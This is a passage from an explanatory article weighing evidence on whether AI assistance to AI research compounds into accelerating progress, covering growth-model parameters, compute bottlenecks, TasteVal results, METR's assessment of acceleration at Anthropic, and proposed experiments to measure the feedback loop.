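Research input is also hard to measure, because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI assistance. Staff numbers and chip supplies have roughly tripled each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input has been growing faster than threefold a year, the ratio is lower than the estimate.

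Researchers usually estimate efficiency by taking a model's improvement and subtracting the effect of extra training computation. If a company used half as much computation as outsiders think, its methods were twice as efficient as they think. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the training computation for Claude models have typically been too high. If the error is larger for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has grown faster than outsiders believed and the ratio is higher.

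The model also assumes that R rises in proportion to A, which may be too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues split this link into two steps, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, growth accelerates only if research input more than doubles over those 4.5 points, so each point must add more than about 15% to research input.

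Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If that gain came over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, productivity rose by about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold estimate too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They add that it seems to be getting stronger, which an average may not show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the recent gain would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

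### The case for compounding

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the boldest version of the argument in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They considered a "software intelligence explosion", meaning runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. A gain in efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the chips it has, and that model then helps more in finding the next gain.

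Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that these gains will soon compound into faster AI progress. Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Some of the evidence concerns how much AI companies use their own models. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from about $1,000 of AI coding a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures measure how much work people hand over to AI, not how much faster research goes as a result.

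The rest of Patel's case comes from mathematics, where AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems by working persistently and connecting ideas from different fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new areas. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains better models. Patel's example is the transformer. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, people already had the main ideas and could have invented it two years earlier.

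The example also shows a weakness in the comparison, because a system can check a step in a proof with very little computation but has to train a new kind of network to test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of language network, is much larger in big training runs. A long automated search on small models might therefore have tested the transformer but produced weaker evidence for pursuing it.

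### Harder ideas and low ceilings

In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Studies of software find the same pattern, which corresponds to a positive β. This means that a single boost to research wears off, but the gains could still compound if AI increases research input faster than ideas get harder to find.

Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only some kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Other methods have improved by several powers of ten and may have further to go.

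Amdahl's law sets a similar limit for a whole training run. If AI can improve only half of the work, the run can never become more than twice as fast. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI also learned to improve the other half. Kernels and program speed are likely to improve first because they are easy to test, while new architectures take much longer to evaluate.

### Experiments and chips

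Erdil objects that new ideas are of little use without chips to test them on, which in effect means that R can't keep up with A. Experiments already use most of the computing at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs.

The strength of the objection depends on how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose salaries are a third of research spending and computing is the rest. If the company divides its money well, 1% more research labour raises R by about a third of 1%. If that relationship held for much larger increases, ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips would raise R by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, the extra researchers might add nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*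 used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to test which case is closer to the truth, but the results were inconclusive.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same growth equation but makes the strong assumption that experimental computing is the only research input. Under that assumption, better AI researchers do not speed up progress unless they also bring in more chips.

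The gains may well compound into faster AI progress. A company with better models can earn more money and buy more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a second feedback loop. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres and find power for them, and it depends on investors, who still provide much of the money. But it weakens any argument that assumes a fixed stock of chips. Erdil, who accepts that AI will eventually automate all work, gave 2040 as a median date in Patel's November 2026 discussion.

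### Gains that need large models

A further objection is that many past improvements help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers who kept increasing their computing gained efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands. Those who stayed small gained much less, about as much as they gained from better hardware. The improvements that depended on scale included the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies might therefore find fewer improvements and get less from each one.

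Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case where capability equals T × min(A, T). T is training computation and A measures algorithmic progress. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect until the company gets more chips. In this case, AI could keep improving algorithms rapidly while the models stopped improving.

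One reply is that researchers may have found methods for large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that improvements whose benefits grow with scale had contributed very little. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's evidence shows conclusively that scale matters, but not that it must matter as much in future.

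### AlphaEvolve and its own training

AlphaEvolve already forms a feedback loop with Gemini. It runs on Gemini, and Google DeepMind has used it to cut Gemini's training time by 1% and to help design Gemini's chips.

Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, so the existence of a loop is little evidence that it is strong. In the accelerating row of the table, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency shortens the next 12-month doubling by about 0.2%, or less than a day. Google has not reported that this saving helped a later Gemini find anything sooner. Newer models also don't always find more. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had trouble with LLVM's inlining rules.

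### Choosing experiments well

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested the claim that better researchers need fewer experiments, which is the main reply to concerns about the chip shortage. They gave AI models eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts working under the same conditions.

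The score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If this carried over to research at the leading companies, it would considerably ease the chip shortage, because running the right experiment first has much the same effect as having a faster chip.

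The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. The two trends can differ because progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert's result improves from 0.95 to 1 during the last 20 of 40 hours. A model whose results are only about 5% better throughout reaches 1 after 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient.

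The tasks also had quick and reliable scores, unlike much of AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The experts had access to the scoring method, so the lower figure probably understates how the model compares with people.

None of the 540 final submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the published literature. The experts didn't invent one either, so the result may reflect the tasks and the time limit as much as the models.

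### Faster progress at Anthropic

The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

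The estimate is uncertain. METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

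Even a true doubling would not prove that the gains compound. If AI doubled the speed of research once and gave no further speedup, progress would continue steadily at the new speed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump around the release of Claude Mythos. The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models.

Estimates of the effect on individual researchers shrink as they get closer to measuring progress:

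- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from the same figure that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the code is as good as before, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.
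- In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.
- *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

The last two figures are consistent under Amdahl's law if engineering accounts for about a third of the time that progress takes. The rest would include waiting for experiments to finish.

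Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress partly supports both sides. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Progress therefore depends less on larger training runs than many outsiders assumed. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can need much more computing to discover how to train a model than to train the final version.

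### How to measure the loop

A direct test would keep people and chips the same and change only the AI. Researchers could give one team last year's model and a similar team this year's, then compare how much each improves training efficiency in three months. They could use the improvements to train a new model with the same amount of computation, give that model to the next team and repeat. If the gains compound, each round should improve efficiency by a larger percentage than the one before.

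No one has published such a test. At Anthropic, staff and computing grew while the models improved. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but researchers also had more computing for experiments. TasteVal held the chips constant, but nobody used the models' discoveries to train the next model. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent improved small language models, not the model doing the research.

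Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experimental computing different teams receive, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either alone, computing would probably limit how much extra AI researchers could contribute. Companies could also publish how much computation they used to train each model, which would show how fast efficiency is growing.

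Researchers could run the full test on small models, where a round would take days instead of months. If the loop accelerated there, it would be the first direct evidence of compounding, though the loop might still stall in the large training runs that companies care about most.
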